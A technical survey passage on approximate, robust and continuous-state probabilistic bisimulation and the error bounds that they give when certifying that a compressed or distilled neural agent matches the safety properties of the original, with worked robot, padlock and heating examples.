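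If the target is an unsafe state, an upper bound of 0.48 holds for every scheduler that commits to an action on entering a state, but fails for a late one. An agent that rechecks its sensors while it waits may well behave like a late scheduler, so a certificate for all policies must cover late schedulers too. *Finite Optimal Control for Time-Bounded Reachability in CTMDPs and Continuous-Time Markov Games* (Rabe and Schewe, 2010) shows that a fairly simple scheduler attains the worst case for time-bounded reachability. It uses only the current state and the remaining time, never randomises, and changes its choices finitely often.

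Uniformisation can change the information available to a scheduler. If a scheduler has no clock but can use the history of visited states, the extra jumps give it a rough measure of elapsed time. Neuhäußer and colleagues prove that such schedulers can achieve higher probabilities after a variant of uniformisation that adds copies of states instead of loops. The achievable probabilities stay the same for schedulers that use only the current state, with or without the total elapsed time. An engineer who uniformises a model and then looks for the worst policy with memory but no clock may therefore find one that the original model doesn't allow.

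### Small errors in probabilities and rates

Exact equality of rates is a lot to ask of a compressed agent. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, relax it with two separate tolerances. In an (ε, δ)-bisimulation, related states s and t have the same labels and meet two further conditions:

- |ln E(s) − ln E(t)| ≤ δ, so the exit rates differ by a factor of at most e^δ.
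- For every set A of states, the probability of jumping from s into A exceeds the probability of jumping from t into states related to A by at most ε.

An older notion puts a single absolute tolerance on the rates, which can treat very different changes as equal. In one of the paper's examples, a tolerance of 1 covers both a shift in jump probability from 0.5 to 0.524 and a shift from 0.5 to 0.048.

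For (ε, δ)-bisimilar states, Spork and colleagues prove that the probabilities of reaching a goal state within time t differ by at most

1 − e^(−qt·(e^δ·(1 + ε) − 1)),

where q is the highest exit rate. (The goal can just as well be an unsafe state.) The bound comes from uniformisation. At each jump the two chains may diverge with probability at most τ = e^δ·(1 + ε) − 1, and averaging over the Poisson number of jumps gives 1 − e^(−qtτ).

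When the rates match exactly, this bound cannot be improved in general, but over long periods it requires a very small ε. For example, if an agent makes one decision per second on average for 10 hours, qt is 36,000, and guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.01 requires ε to be below about 0.0000003. The bound also approaches 1 as time passes, even if only the rates differ and both agents eventually reach the same states.

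Spork and colleagues therefore derive other bounds for chains that differ only in speed. One bound compares these chains with an *Erlang chain*, a sequence of exponential delays. The two job-handling agents show how much the choice of bound and model matters. Their rates differ by a factor of two, so δ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. One model includes every job, while another includes only failures, which occur at rates of 0.01 and 0.02 per hour. Both models give the same failure probabilities, because a completed job returns the system to the same state.

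| Model of the two agents | Bound from uniformisation | Bound from an Erlang chain | True difference within 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures only | 0.181 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| Every job | almost 1 | 0.81 | 0.086 |

The Erlang bound is exact in the failures-only model, but neither bound is very useful in the other model. Another bound, which uses the eigenvalues of the matrix of jump probabilities, does shrink to zero over time, but it can be far too large at first. Spork and colleagues call the practical applicability of their bounds questionable, and they leave open how well (ε, δ)-bisimulation preserves CSL formulas in general.

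### Neural controllers and fixed control intervals

A neural controller can violate two assumptions behind these results, one of which is that there are finitely many states. A network that reads camera images or joint angles has a continuum of possible inputs. Partition refinement needs a finite chain, so it can't be applied unless someone groups these inputs into finitely many states.

The other assumption is that delays are exponential. Many controllers act at fixed intervals, say every 0.1 seconds. An exponential delay with the same mean lasts longer than 0.2 seconds with probability 0.135, while the real controller never waits that long. A CTMDP of such a controller would include slow reactions that can't happen and bursts of decisions much faster than the hardware allows. Two agents could be bisimilar in this model even though it misrepresents the timing of both.

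If everything relevant happens at the control intervals, a discrete-time model is the better choice. At 10 decisions per second, a ten-hour limit becomes a bound of 360,000 steps, and PCTL is enough. But this model omits anything that happens between two decisions, such as a brief collision. If failures arrive at random times while the controller acts at fixed ones, an engineer can approximate each fixed delay with an Erlang chain. With n stages, the standard deviation of the delay is 1/√n of its mean, so reducing it to 10% of the mean takes 100 stages per delay, which makes the model larger accordingly.

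Song and colleagues credit Josée Desharnais and Prakash Panangaden with showing in 2003 that CSL also characterises bisimulation for continuous-time processes with continuous states. The result covers processes without open choices, which is the right setting for two fixed agents. It establishes what follows if the agents are bisimilar, but partition refinement can't search for a bisimulation by listing the states.

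## When the match is only approximate

Bisimulation requires probabilities to match exactly, and compression changes them. Suppose the original delivery robot always drives slowly and crashes with probability 0.01. Its quantised copy samples its actions and drives fast once in 10,000 times, which raises the crash probability to 0.1 on those occasions. The copy's overall crash probability is 0.9999 · 0.01 + 0.0001 · 0.1 = 0.010009. The original satisfies P≤0.01 [ F unsafe ] but the copy doesn't, so the two aren't bisimilar, although hardly anyone would care about a difference of 0.000009.

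A network that always takes its top-scoring action can avoid this, because rounding its weights may leave every top choice unchanged. If the agent samples its actions, rounding shifts nearly every probability a little, and only matches that don't depend on the exact values are sure to survive. *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains*, by Fatmi and colleagues, identifies those matches. Two different states stay bisimilar under every change to the existing probabilities only if they have the same label and every possible successor of one also stays bisimilar, under every such change, to every possible successor of the other. Because two agents' chains have no states in common, all runs of both agents must then show the same labels in the same order, which rules out an agent that sometimes docks and sometimes crashes.

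### Measuring the mismatch

The *total variation* between two distributions μ and ν is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of outcomes:

TV(μ, ν) = max over all sets A of |μ(A) − ν(A)|.

In a corridor, slow driving leads to a crash with probability 0.01 and fast driving with probability 0.10, so the total variation distance between their outcomes is 0.09. This is also the smallest probability of a mismatch under any coupling of the two distributions. The pairing of robots in the section on finite systems achieved this minimum, because the probability that one robot crashed while the other docked was 0.09.

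Total variation counts every mismatch as equally bad. At the junction, a robot that turns left and one that turns right have total variation 1, even though the two corridors are bisimilar. The *Wasserstein distance* corrects this. It starts from a distance d between states and measures the cheapest way to turn one distribution into the other, when moving probability from u to v costs d(u, v):

W_d(μ, ν) = min over couplings ω of Σ ω(u, v) · d(u, v).

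If d is 1 for every pair of different states, this is total variation again. If d(left corridor, right corridor) is 0, the distance between the two turns is also 0.

The *bisimulation distance* δ uses itself as the cost. It is 1 for two states with different labels, and otherwise

δ(s, t) = W_δ(P(s, ·), P(t, ·)).

δ appears on both sides of this equation, and the distance is the smallest solution. To approximate it, one can set δ to 0 for all pairs with equal labels and apply the equation repeatedly. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) gives a more intuitive reading. The distance is the probability that the two systems ever show different labels when they run side by side, with their moves coupled to minimise that probability. It is zero exactly when the states are bisimilar, and it bounds the difference between their probabilities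 of satisfying any condition on labels, with or without a deadline.

An *ε-bisimulation* limits the mismatch at each step instead of over the whole run. It is the (ε, δ)-bisimulation of the previous section without the tolerance on rates: a symmetric relation R between states with equal labels such that, whenever R relates s and t,

P(s, A) ≤ P(t, R(A)) + ε for every set A of states,

where R(A) contains the states that R relates to some state in A. Spork and colleagues show that it amounts to a coupling in which the next states are again related with probability at least 1 − ε.

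Tolerances add up. If a pruned agent is 0.001-bisimilar to the original, and its quantised version is 0.002-bisimilar to the pruned agent, then the quantised version is 0.003-bisimilar to the original. Enough small steps can therefore produce an agent that has nothing in common with the original. The worst-case time to find the largest ε-bisimulation grows as the seventh power of the number of states. For two policies in the sepsis MDP, with about 1,400 states in total, that is on the order of 10²² operations.

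### From one decision to n steps

For two agents in the same MDP, there is a simpler route that compares their action probabilities directly. Suppose that both policies look only at the current state and that

TV(π(· | s), π′(· | s)) ≤ ε in every state s.

Start both agents in the same state and couple their choices so that they pick the same action as often as possible, which happens with probability at least 1 − ε. When they agree, let the environment respond identically to both, so that they land in the same next state. Now repeat. The two runs are still identical after n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. An event that depends only on the first n steps, such as reaching an unsafe state within 100 steps, can come out differently only if the runs have separated. Its probabilities under the two agents therefore differ by at most

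1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ nε.

An ε of 0.0001 is just small enough to keep the difference below 0.01 over 100 steps. The bound can't be improved in general. If the original never fails and the compressed agent picks a fatal action with probability ε at every step, the difference after n steps is exactly 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

For agents that never randomise, the total variation in each state is either 0 or 1, so a single disagreement in any state makes ε equal to 1 and the bound useless. An ε-bisimulation can allow for such disagreements because it compares where the actions lead. For the robot that turns right instead of left, this reduces ε from 1 to 0.

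### Every state, or the average state

The condition must hold in every state, but distillation doesn't ensure that, because training minimises a loss averaged over the states in the training data. For example, two students could both have an average total variation of 0.0001 from their teacher. One might err with probability 0.0001 in every state, while the other copies the teacher perfectly except in one situation, which comes up once in 10,000 decisions and in which it always does something else. If that situation is a corridor with a person in it, the second student is the greater concern, even though both have the same loss.

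The average mismatch still gives a useful bound. The runs can separate at a given step only if they were still together before it, so the chance that they separate there is at most the average mismatch over the states that the *teacher* visits at that step. Over n steps, the bound is n times the average. The student's behavior after separating doesn't affect the bound, which already counts every separated run as a possible failure. Over 100 steps from an ordinary start, both students are therefore within 0.01 of the teacher.

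But this bound requires the true average in deployment, and a training loss only estimates that from a sample. A sample of 10,000 independent decisions has a 37% chance of containing no instance of the second student's bad situation. The bound also covers only the starting states over which the average was taken. If the robot is restarted in the corridor with the person, the second student goes wrong at once. The uniform condition would have covered this start too.

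The usual losses are also weak evidence about total variation. Distillation often minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. By Pinsker's inequality, the average total variation is at most the square root of half the average divergence. A loss of 0.01 therefore guarantees only that the average total variation is at most 0.071, and n times 0.071 exceeds 1 after 15 steps. Guaranteeing an average of at most 0.0001 this way would require a loss of 0.00000002.

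### Error bounds for PCTL

The literature has several bounds of this kind for approximately bisimilar states, and they aren't equally trustworthy. D'Innocenzo, Abate and Katoen (2012), in *Robust PCTL Model Checking*, used a looser relation than ε-bisimulation. It compares probabilities only for sets of states that are closed, meaning that no link of the relation leads out of them. For related states, they bound the difference in the probability of being in a closed set after k steps by

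ε · (m + ε · Σ rᵢ)ᵏ⁻¹,

where m is the number of separate groups that the relation forms and rᵢ is the radius of group i, the number of links from its most central state to its farthest. This usually grows exponentially with k.

It also seems to be wrong. Suppose there are aisles numbered 0 to 100, where aisle i leads to a crash with probability i/100 and otherwise to the dock. The original robot always enters aisle 0 and the compressed robot always enters aisle 100. The relation links each aisle to its neighbours and links the two robots' starting states. It satisfies the looser definition with ε = 0.01, because neighbouring aisles differ by 0.01 and both robots enter the group of aisles with certainty. The four groups are the starts, aisles, dock and crash, and their radii add up to 51. For two steps the formula gives 0.01 · (4 + 0.51) ≈ 0.045, but the actual difference is 1, because the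 original never crashes and the compressed robot always does. The proof accounts for how much probability goes to each group but not for where in the group it lands. Under the stricter definition of ε-bisimulation the two robots don't match, because aisle 100 isn't directly linked to aisle 0.

Spork and colleagues cite a theorem of Bian and Abate that gives the same bound as the coupling argument. If two states are ε-bisimilar, the probability of any event that depends on the labels of the first k steps differs between them by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. The theorem can also bound the error from dividing a continuous space into cells.

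This theorem covers one probability at a time, but PCTL formulas can nest one probability bound inside another. *Sound Approximate and Asymptotic Probabilistic Bisimulations for PCTL* (Bartoletti, Murgia and Zunino, 2023) covers all of PCTL, provided that every "until" in the formula has the same step limit n. Its relation allows an error δ per step (here a plain number, not the bisimulation distance) and ignores everything after a fixed number of steps. The paper sets n̄ = n · k_U + k_X + 1, where k_U and k_X are the nesting depths of "until" and "next" in the formula. If two states match for n̄ steps and one satisfies the formula, the other satisfies it with every probability threshold relaxed by n̄ · δ.

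The formula about failed brakes from the section on finite systems has two nested "next" operators, so n̄ is 3. It meant that after one step, the robot is never in a state where it will collide next with probability 0.5 or more. For the compressed robot, the guarantee is that after one step, it has at most a 3δ probability of being in a state where it will collide next with probability 0.5 + 3δ or more.

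Bartoletti and colleagues test the bound on a padlock with a five-digit code. The ideal padlock never opens, but the real one opens if a thief, who never repeats a guess, enters the right code. After 1,000 guesses, the real padlock is open with probability 0.01, and the theorem gives a bound of 0.0101. The thief is certain to open it within 100,000 guesses, so a relation with no limit on the number of guesses would not help.

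The agent from the first section fails with probability 0.0001 at every step, while the original never fails. Over 100 steps, the true difference in their probability of failure is 0.00995.

| Bound | What it covers | Value for this agent |
|---|---|---|
| D'Innocenzo and colleagues | Closed sets of states | about 6 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ | Any event in the first k steps | 0.00995 |
| Bartoletti and colleagues | PCTL with a step limit, including nested formulas | 0.0101 |

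A more lasting idea in the paper by D'Innocenzo and colleagues is the robust formula, whose truth doesn't depend on small shifts in its thresholds. For an engineer this means leaving a margin. If the requirement is a failure probability of at most 0.01 over 100 steps and ε is 0.00001, the two agents' failure probabilities differ by at most 0.001. The bound therefore guarantees that the compressed agent meets the requirement only if the original's failure probability is at most 0.009. If the original fails with probability 0.0099, the bound can't show whether the compressed agent meets the requirement, and someone has to check that agent directly.

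### A small risk that never goes away

All of these bounds rise with the number of steps, and so does the actual probability of failure for the agent that fails with probability 0.0001 per step.

| Steps | Original fails | Compressed agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.00995 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.095 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.632 |
| No limit | 0 | 1 |

At ten decisions per second, 10,000 steps take less than 17 minutes. The two agents are 0.0001-bisimilar, but their bisimulation distance is 1, the largest possible, because ε measures the difference at a single step while the distance measures it over the entire run.

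Reinforcement learning commonly discounts the future: it multiplies whatever happens at step t by γᵗ, for some γ below 1. The same can be done to the bisimulation distance by multiplying the Wasserstein term by γ. With γ = 0.99, the discounted distance between the two agents is

0.99 · 0.0001 / (1 − 0.99 · 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098.

This agent is certain to fail, even though its discounted distance of 0.0098 from the original looks like a risk of one in a hundred. An agent that fails with probability 0.0099 on its first step and never again has the same discounted distance. An agent that always works for 999 steps and always fails on the thousandth has a discounted distance of only about 0.00004.

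Bartoletti and colleagues reject discounting for this reason. A cryptographic protocol has to stay secure for a number of steps that grows with the length of its key, and an exponential discount makes a protocol that breaks at the end of that period look almost identical to one that doesn't break. They prefer an explicit step limit, within which every failure counts fully. This seems right for safety requirements as well. A discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of roughly 100 steps, and an engineer who wants that horizon can write F≤100 instead. The same objection applies to learned latent models if their guarantees are discounted.

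### Tasks that end

Most delivery robots make trips that each end at a dock or in a crash. In that case a bound without a step limit is possible, but ε-bisimilarity alone isn't enough to give one. Spork and colleagues give three states that are ε-bisimilar to one another for any ε above zero but reach a goal state with probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1.

The trouble comes from relating states that can reach the goal to states that can't. Spork and colleagues present a repair from control theory: give every state that can't reach the goal a special label of its own. ε-bisimilar states must have equal labels, so the relation can no longer mix the two kinds. The difference in the probability of ever reaching the goal is then at most

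ε · E(N),

where N is the number of steps until the system reaches either the goal or a state with the special label. "Goal" can again mean an unsafe state. The coupling argument explains the formula: the runs separate with probability at most ε per step, and on average there are E(N) steps in which it could happen.

Suppose that trips take 50 steps on average and half of them end at the dock. If compression moves a probability of 0.0001 per step from docking to crashing, the bound is 50 · 0.0001 = 0.005, which is also the true difference here. The never-failing original gets no such guarantee. It can't reach a failure state, so it carries the special label, and the compressed agent doesn't. The two are therefore no longer ε-bisimilar, and the theorem doesn't apply.

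The special labels usually agree for networks that sample their actions. The softmax function, the standard way to turn a network's scores into probabilities, gives every action some probability, however small. A crash is then impossible only where no sequence of actions could cause one, which depends on the environment, not the network. The labels can differ if the compressed agent always takes its highest-scoring action instead of sampling.

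Spork and colleagues extend this bound to approximate weak bisimulation, where E(N) counts label changes instead of steps. In the example, each trip has only one label change, but the tolerance has to cover the whole trip and becomes 0.005, so the product is the same.

A more intuitive relation, *ε-perturbed bisimulation*, relates two chains if small changes to their probabilities would make them exactly bisimilar, but it is awkward to use. It can relate one chain to a second but not to a third that is exactly bisimilar to the second, so replacing the original agent's chain with its quotient before the comparison may change the result. Deciding whether the relation holds is NP-complete, so no fast general algorithm is known. It is also much stricter than ε-bisimulation. For any ε up to 1/4, however small, some ε-bisimilar chains cannot be made exactly bisimilar by changes of up to 1/4 per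 state.

Approximate relations also allow larger merges than exact bisimulation, which raises the question of what probabilities a merged state should have. The standard method copies them from one of its members. Zacchia Lun, Wheatley and colleagues (2018), in *Approximate Abstractions of Markov Chains with Interval Decision Processes*, construct a compromise instead. Take three states that move to three classes with these probabilities:

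- 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20
- 0.45, 0.33 and 0.22
- 0.44, 0.30 and 0.26

Copying the second state gives an error of 0.05, the smallest for any of the three members. An artificial state with probabilities 0.47, 0.30 and 0.23 is within 0.03 of all three. Over a few hundred steps, reducing ε by 40% in this way can determine whether a bound is useful.

### Robust bisimilarity

The failing agent shows another weakness of the bisimulation distance. Its distance from the original is 0 if its failure probability is exactly 0, but 1 for any probability above 0. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi et al.) points out that this jump makes it unsafe to merge the two states when the probabilities are only estimates.

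Such a jump can occur when only the probabilities of existing events change. Fatmi and colleagues compare a fair coin with one that lands on tails with probability 0.5 + ε, tossing both forever. The distance between the two coins is 1 for every ε above zero. Over an infinite run, the fraction of tails settles at a different value for each coin, so an observer of the whole run can tell with certainty which coin it was. Two robots that choose between left and right at every junction, one evenly and one with probability 0.5001, are also at distance 1 if the labels record the turns.

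The repair is to require that the two runs eventually meet. Two states are *robustly bisimilar* if some coupling brings them, with probability 1, to the same state without their labels ever differing along the way. Once the runs meet, they stay identical. Small changes in the probabilities then cause only small changes in the distance, because with high probability the runs meet within some number of steps k, and a small enough change rarely affects those k steps. The guarantee also covers changes that add transitions, such as a small chance of failure where there was none. The theorem gives no rate, so an engineer can't use it to work out how small the changes must be for a given agent.

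The two agents' induced chains are separate copies, so their runs can meet only in final states that the engineer has made common to both, such as the dock and the crash. Under this requirement, bisimilar agents can be robustly bisimilar if every trip ends in one of these states, but not if the agents run forever.

In 2026, Fatmi and colleagues proved that the distance between bisimilar states responds continuously to small changes in the probabilities if and only if the states are robustly bisimilar. They also analyzed states that aren't bisimilar. In one example, a state is at distance 0.05 from each of two others, but after an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities, one distance is still close to 0.05 and the other is 1. A small computed distance between an original and a compressed agent is therefore weak evidence by itself if the model's probabilities are estimates. Their test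 for continuity runs in polynomial time and usually takes little time compared with computing the distance.

The 2025 algorithm for robust bisimilarity begins with the ordinary classes and refines them:

1. Discard every pair of states that can't reach an identical state by moving only through pairs still on the list.
2. Split the classes so that what remains is again an equivalence relation and a bisimulation.
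3. Repeat until nothing changes.

The algorithm's worst-case running time grows with the sixth power of the number of states. Fatmi and colleagues built it into PRISM and ran it on 170 models. It finished in under a minute on 152 of them and ran out of memory on 10. The robust quotient was larger than the ordinary one in only four of the 13 model families that the algorithm could handle, but in those four the difference was sometimes very large.

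| Model | States | Ordinary quotient | Robust quotient | Time, ordinary | Time, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded retransmission protocol | 5,192 | 16 | 2,765 | 0.02 s | 103 s |
| Crowds, the anonymity protocol | 111,294 | 81 | 38,770 | 0.19 s | 2,947 s |
| Coupled oscillators | 6,436 | 5,148 | 5,149 | 0.10 s | 0.12 s |
| Set isolation, a randomised algorithm | 8,196 | 19 | 27 | 0.03 s | 22 s |

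Crowds was also one of the best results for ordinary merging in the section on finite systems, but most of that reduction depends on the real probabilities matching the model exactly. A protocol's designer chooses many of its probabilities, whereas those in the sepsis MDP came from patient records, so a quotient of that MDP would need this check even before anyone compressed the policy.

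## Continuous states and observations

The definition of bisimulation and the theorem that links it to logic both extend to continuous states. Partition refinement and the tests for approximate and robust bisimilarity don't, because they need a finite list of states, which a robot with continuous sensor readings doesn't have.

### Labelled Markov processes

In a continuous space, the probability of moving to any single state is usually zero. For example, if a robot drives forward about a metre with a normally distributed error, the probability that it stops at exactly 1.02 metres is zero. A model therefore has to assign probabilities to sets of states, such as "between 1.0 and 1.1 metres". As in continuous time, some sets are too irregular to have a well-defined length, so the model assigns probabilities only to measurable sets.

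Blute, Desharnais and colleagues (1997), in *Bisimulation for Labelled Markov Processes*, turned this into a definition. A labelled Markov process consists of:

- a space X of states, with a collection of measurable sets
- a set of actions (these are the "labels" in the name, and have nothing to do with labels such as "unsafe")
- for each action a, a function τₐ(x, C), which is the probability of moving from state x into the measurable set C under a.

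For a fixed state, the probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that the system refuses the action. For a fixed set C, τₐ(x, C) must be a measurable function of x, so that it can be integrated.

In a finite chain, bisimulation only needs to compare the probabilities of moving to each class. *Expressiveness of probabilistic modal logics*, by Clerc, Fijalkow and colleagues, shows why this fails for continuous states. Suppose that state p jumps to a random point between 0 and 1, while state q and all of those points do nothing. Put p and q in one class and every other state in a class of its own. Both p and q then move to each class with probability zero, so they pass the test even though only p moves. The correct condition requires τₐ(x, C) = τₐ(y, C), for any x and y in the same class, on every measurable set C that is a union of classes. The interval from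 0 to 1 is such a union, and p moves into it with probability 1 and q with probability 0.

### A logic without negation

Josée Desharnais, Abbas Edalat and Prakash Panangaden proved that a very small logic characterises bisimulation on these processes. It has three constructions:

- ⊤, which is true in every state
- φ ∧ ψ, meaning "φ and ψ"
- ⟨a⟩ₚ φ, meaning that action a leads to a state satisfying φ with probability greater than p, where p is a rational number.

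If the state space is analytic and there are countably many actions, two states are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas. A space is analytic if it is the continuous image of a complete metric space with a countable dense subset. The real line is analytic, as *Bisimulations for Nondeterministic Labeled Markov Processes* (2010) notes, and so is any space of real vectors. The logic does not need negation, which came as a surprise, as Fijalkow, Klin and Panangaden recall in *Expressiveness of Probabilistic Modal Logics, Revisited*.

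The proof by Clerc and colleagues makes it less surprising. Let x and y satisfy the same formulas.

1. For each formula φ, x and y give the same probability to the set of states where φ holds. Otherwise some rational p would lie between the two probabilities, and ⟨a⟩ₚ φ would tell x and y apart.
2. If two distributions have the same total and agree on a set, they also agree on its complement. This supplies the missing negation. A standard result, Dynkin's π–λ theorem, then extends the agreement to every set that countably many set operations can build from the formulas.
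3. In an analytic space with countably many formulas, these are all the sets that matter: every measurable set that never separates logically equivalent states is among them.

Both assumptions do their work in step 3, and the theorem can fail without either of them.

Sánchez Terraf (2010), in *Unprovability of the Logical Characterization of Bisimulation*, constructs a process on a non-analytic space where the logic fails to characterise bisimulation. For a class of spaces just beyond the analytic ones (projections of coanalytic sets), the characterisation can't be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics. On every measurable space, the logic does characterise a weaker notion, event bisimilarity, which uses a collection of measurable sets instead of a relation between states. Moroni and Sánchez Terraf (2023), in *The Zhou Ordinal of Labelled Markov Processes over Separable Spaces*, study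 an ordinal number that measures the gap between the two notions. Moroni and Sánchez Terraf (2024), in *A classification of bisimilarities for general Markov decision processes*, show that one proposed way of comparing two separate processes, by placing their states side by side, gives event bisimilarity.

The counterexample with uncountably many actions uses an ordinary space, the interval from 0 to 1. Clerc and colleagues give each number in the interval its own action, which is possible only in the state with that number. State p jumps to a random point in the lower half of the interval and q to a random point in the upper half. No two points in the interval behave alike, so p and q aren't bisimilar. But each formula is finite and contains only finitely many actions, say those numbered 0.2 and 0.7. The chance of landing on exactly one of those points is zero, and the formula doesn't distinguish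 between the other points, so p and q satisfy the same formulas. Clerc and colleagues also prove that the characterisation holds for any number of actions if τₐ(x, C) varies continuously with x and the space is a complete separable metric space.

### Neither failure affects two fixed neural policies

Robots often have a continuum of actions, such as motor torques, so this last counterexample might look relevant. It isn't, for two reasons.

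As before, a certificate needs only the implication from bisimilarity to equal formulas. That direction requires neither an analytic space nor countably many actions, and it covers PCTL. The proof for finite chains carries over with an integral in place of the sum:

xₖ(s) = ∫ xₖ₋₁(s′) P(s, ds′).

If xₖ₋₁ has the same value at bisimilar states, then the set of states where it exceeds a given number is a union of classes, so bisimilar states reach that set with the same probability. The integral depends only on these probabilities, so xₖ also has the same value at bisimilar states.

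The converse usually holds too. Once a policy is fixed, the induced chain has no choice of actions, which amounts to having a single action. Its states are real vectors, and two copies of such a space together still form an analytic space. An ordinary network composes matrix multiplications with continuous functions, so its outputs are measurable, and picking the highest score divides the inputs into finitely many measurable regions. If the environment and the map from states to observations are also measurable, and the policy has no memory, the induced chain meets every condition of the theorem.

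The theory gets harder if something other than the agent still has choices, such as a pedestrian who may walk at any speed. Sánchez Terraf (2012) showed that no countable logic with measurable formulas characterises bisimilarity when a state can have infinitely many options. In *The complexity of bisimilarity on pointmass processes*, Moroni and Sánchez Terraf (2026) prove that the bisimilarity relation is at least an analytic set in the restricted case where each option leads to finitely many states and the options can be listed uniformly.

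### The quotient is usually infinite

The practical problem is that merging bisimilar states rarely leaves a finite number of them. Blute and colleagues describe an exception, a process on the plane with two actions, one that moves it a random distance horizontally and one that moves it a random distance vertically. Both actions are always possible and nothing else is observable, so the whole plane collapses to one state.

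The other example is closer to a real machine. A tank holds gas under pressure, and the environment can measure the pressure, inject gas or pump it out. It cannot inject gas above a high pressure threshold or pump it out below a low one. The probability of moving from normal to high pressure depends on the exact pressure, so a model with only three states (low, normal and high) cannot give one correct probability for the whole normal range, except under very special conditions.

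Suppose a robot that is d metres from a person hits them at the next step with probability e⁻ᵈ. For any two distances, a threshold q between the two probabilities gives a formula, P≤q [ X collision ], that holds at the larger distance and fails at the smaller. Every distance is therefore its own class, and partition refinement would never finish. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Labelled Markov Processes via Finite Approximate Bisimulations*, by Abate, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, says that researchers generally consider it undecidable to compute exact bisimulations on uncountable spaces.

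### Dividing the space into cells

Abate and colleagues therefore replace the process with a finite one that is approximately bisimilar to it:

1. Restrict attention to a bounded region, and divide it into cells S₁, …, S_Q so that all states in a cell have the same labels.
2. Choose one representative point sᵢ in each cell.
3. For each action a, set the probability of moving from cell i to cell j to τₐ(sᵢ, Sⱼ), as if every state in cell i behaved like the representative.
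4. Bound the error this causes, using a Lipschitz condition.

A function is Lipschitz if its value changes by at most a constant k times the distance between its inputs. Here the condition applies to the density Tₐ(s, t) of landing at t from s:

|Tₐ(s′, t) − Tₐ(s″, t)| ≤ k · ‖s′ − s″‖.

This rules out environments without noise, because a deterministic transition has no density. If two nearby states lead to different points, the total variation distance between the outcomes is 1, however close the points are.

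Abate and colleagues set the error ε at each step to the largest value of k × volume × diameter among the cells. After K steps, the probability of an "until" property in the finite model should then differ from its probability in the process by at most εK.

The formula for ε seems to be too small. Let the states be the numbers from 0 to 1, with the upper half labelled "unsafe". From state s, let the next state have density 1 + (s − 1/2) on the upper half and 1 − (s − 1/2) on the lower half, which gives k = 1. With 100 cells of width 0.01, the formula gives ε = 0.01 · 1 · 0.01 = 0.0001. But the probability of landing in the upper half is 0.25 from s = 0 and 0.2525 from 0.005, the midpoint of the same cell. The finite model is already off by 0.0025 after one step. The proof bounds the difference for a single target cell, whereas "unsafe" is a union of 50 cells whose small differences add up.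 The repair is to use the volume V of the whole region:

ε = V · k · δ,

where δ is the largest diameter of any cell. In the example this gives 0.01, which does cover the true error.

For two agents, the errors add. If each induced chain is within εK of its finite model, the agents could still differ by up to 2εK, even with a perfect bisimulation between the two finite models.

### The heating study

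Abate and colleagues tried the method on two adjacent rooms with heaters that can run at any level from 0 (off) to 10 (full power). The state is the pair of room temperatures, which also fluctuate at random, and the heaters are more likely to fail at higher power. The property requires both rooms to stay between 17.5 and 22.5 °C for up to 180 steps, starting from the middle of that range. Dividing the range into five one-degree bins per room gives 25 safe cells.

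PRISM then computed the highest and lowest probabilities of staying in the safe range over all policies on the finite model. The worst policy never turns the heaters on. Running them at full power is safer because the rooms take much longer to overheat than to cool down. After 10 minutes, the probability of still being in the safe range is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with the heaters off and 0.0156 at full power. Under the best policy, the probability is very high for short horizons and drops as the horizon grows, because a heater may fail.

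These numbers are exact for the 25 cells, but not necessarily for the rooms. To keep the total error below 0.01 over 180 steps, ε would have to be below 0.00006. By the corrected formula, one-degree cells could achieve that only if the random disturbances were roughly 35 degrees or more per step. The study shows that an existing model checker can analyse a continuous system in this way, but a safety certificate would need a far finer grid.

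### What a finer grid costs

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For a cube with sides of length 1, it is:

| Dimensions | Cells of width 0.01 | Cells of width 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 10⁴ | 10⁸ |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 10¹⁶ |
| 8 | 10¹⁶ | 10³² |

Storing one byte for each of 10¹⁶ cells takes 10 petabytes, without counting the transitions between them. A width of 0.01 is also not very accurate. If k = 1 and the diameter is measured along the longest side, ε is 0.01, so the bound reaches 1 after 100 steps. Lowering the bound at 100 steps to 0.01 takes cells of width 0.0001. Abate and colleagues point out that Lipschitz constants for each part of the space give better bounds than one global constant, which allows large cells wherever the behaviour changes slowly, but the number of cells still grows exponentially with the dimension.

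If a robot's camera image depends only on the robot's position and heading, the camera adds no dimensions to the state. A grid over those three numbers is enough, provided that someone can compute the image from them. If the image itself has to serve as the state, a grid is infeasible, because dividing each of 64 by 64 grey pixels into 100 intervals would make 100⁴⁰⁹⁶ cells. This is one reason to learn a small model from data instead.

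### Decision boundaries

The Lipschitz condition applies to each action separately. It requires an action such as driving slowly to have similar consequences from two nearby states, but it doesn't require the policy to take that action in both.

If the network that drives slowly in dim aisles and fast in bright ones switches its top choice at a brightness of 0.5, the collision probability is 0.01 at brightness 0.499 and 0.10 at 0.501. The induced chain jumps at this boundary, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Any grid cell that contains the boundary has an error of 0.09, however narrow the cell is. Since ε is the maximum error over all cells, it is at least 0.09, and the k-step bound 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ exceeds 0.6 after ten steps.

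The average error may be much smaller. If brightness is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and cells are 0.01 wide, the robot is in the boundary cell only 1% of the time. The boundary then adds at most 0.01 · 0.09 = 0.0009 to the average error per step, and narrower cells reduce this further. But many controllers drive the system towards their decision boundary. A thermostat that heats below 20 degrees and switches off above it keeps the room close to 20, so the system may spend most of its time in the cells where the abstraction's error is largest.

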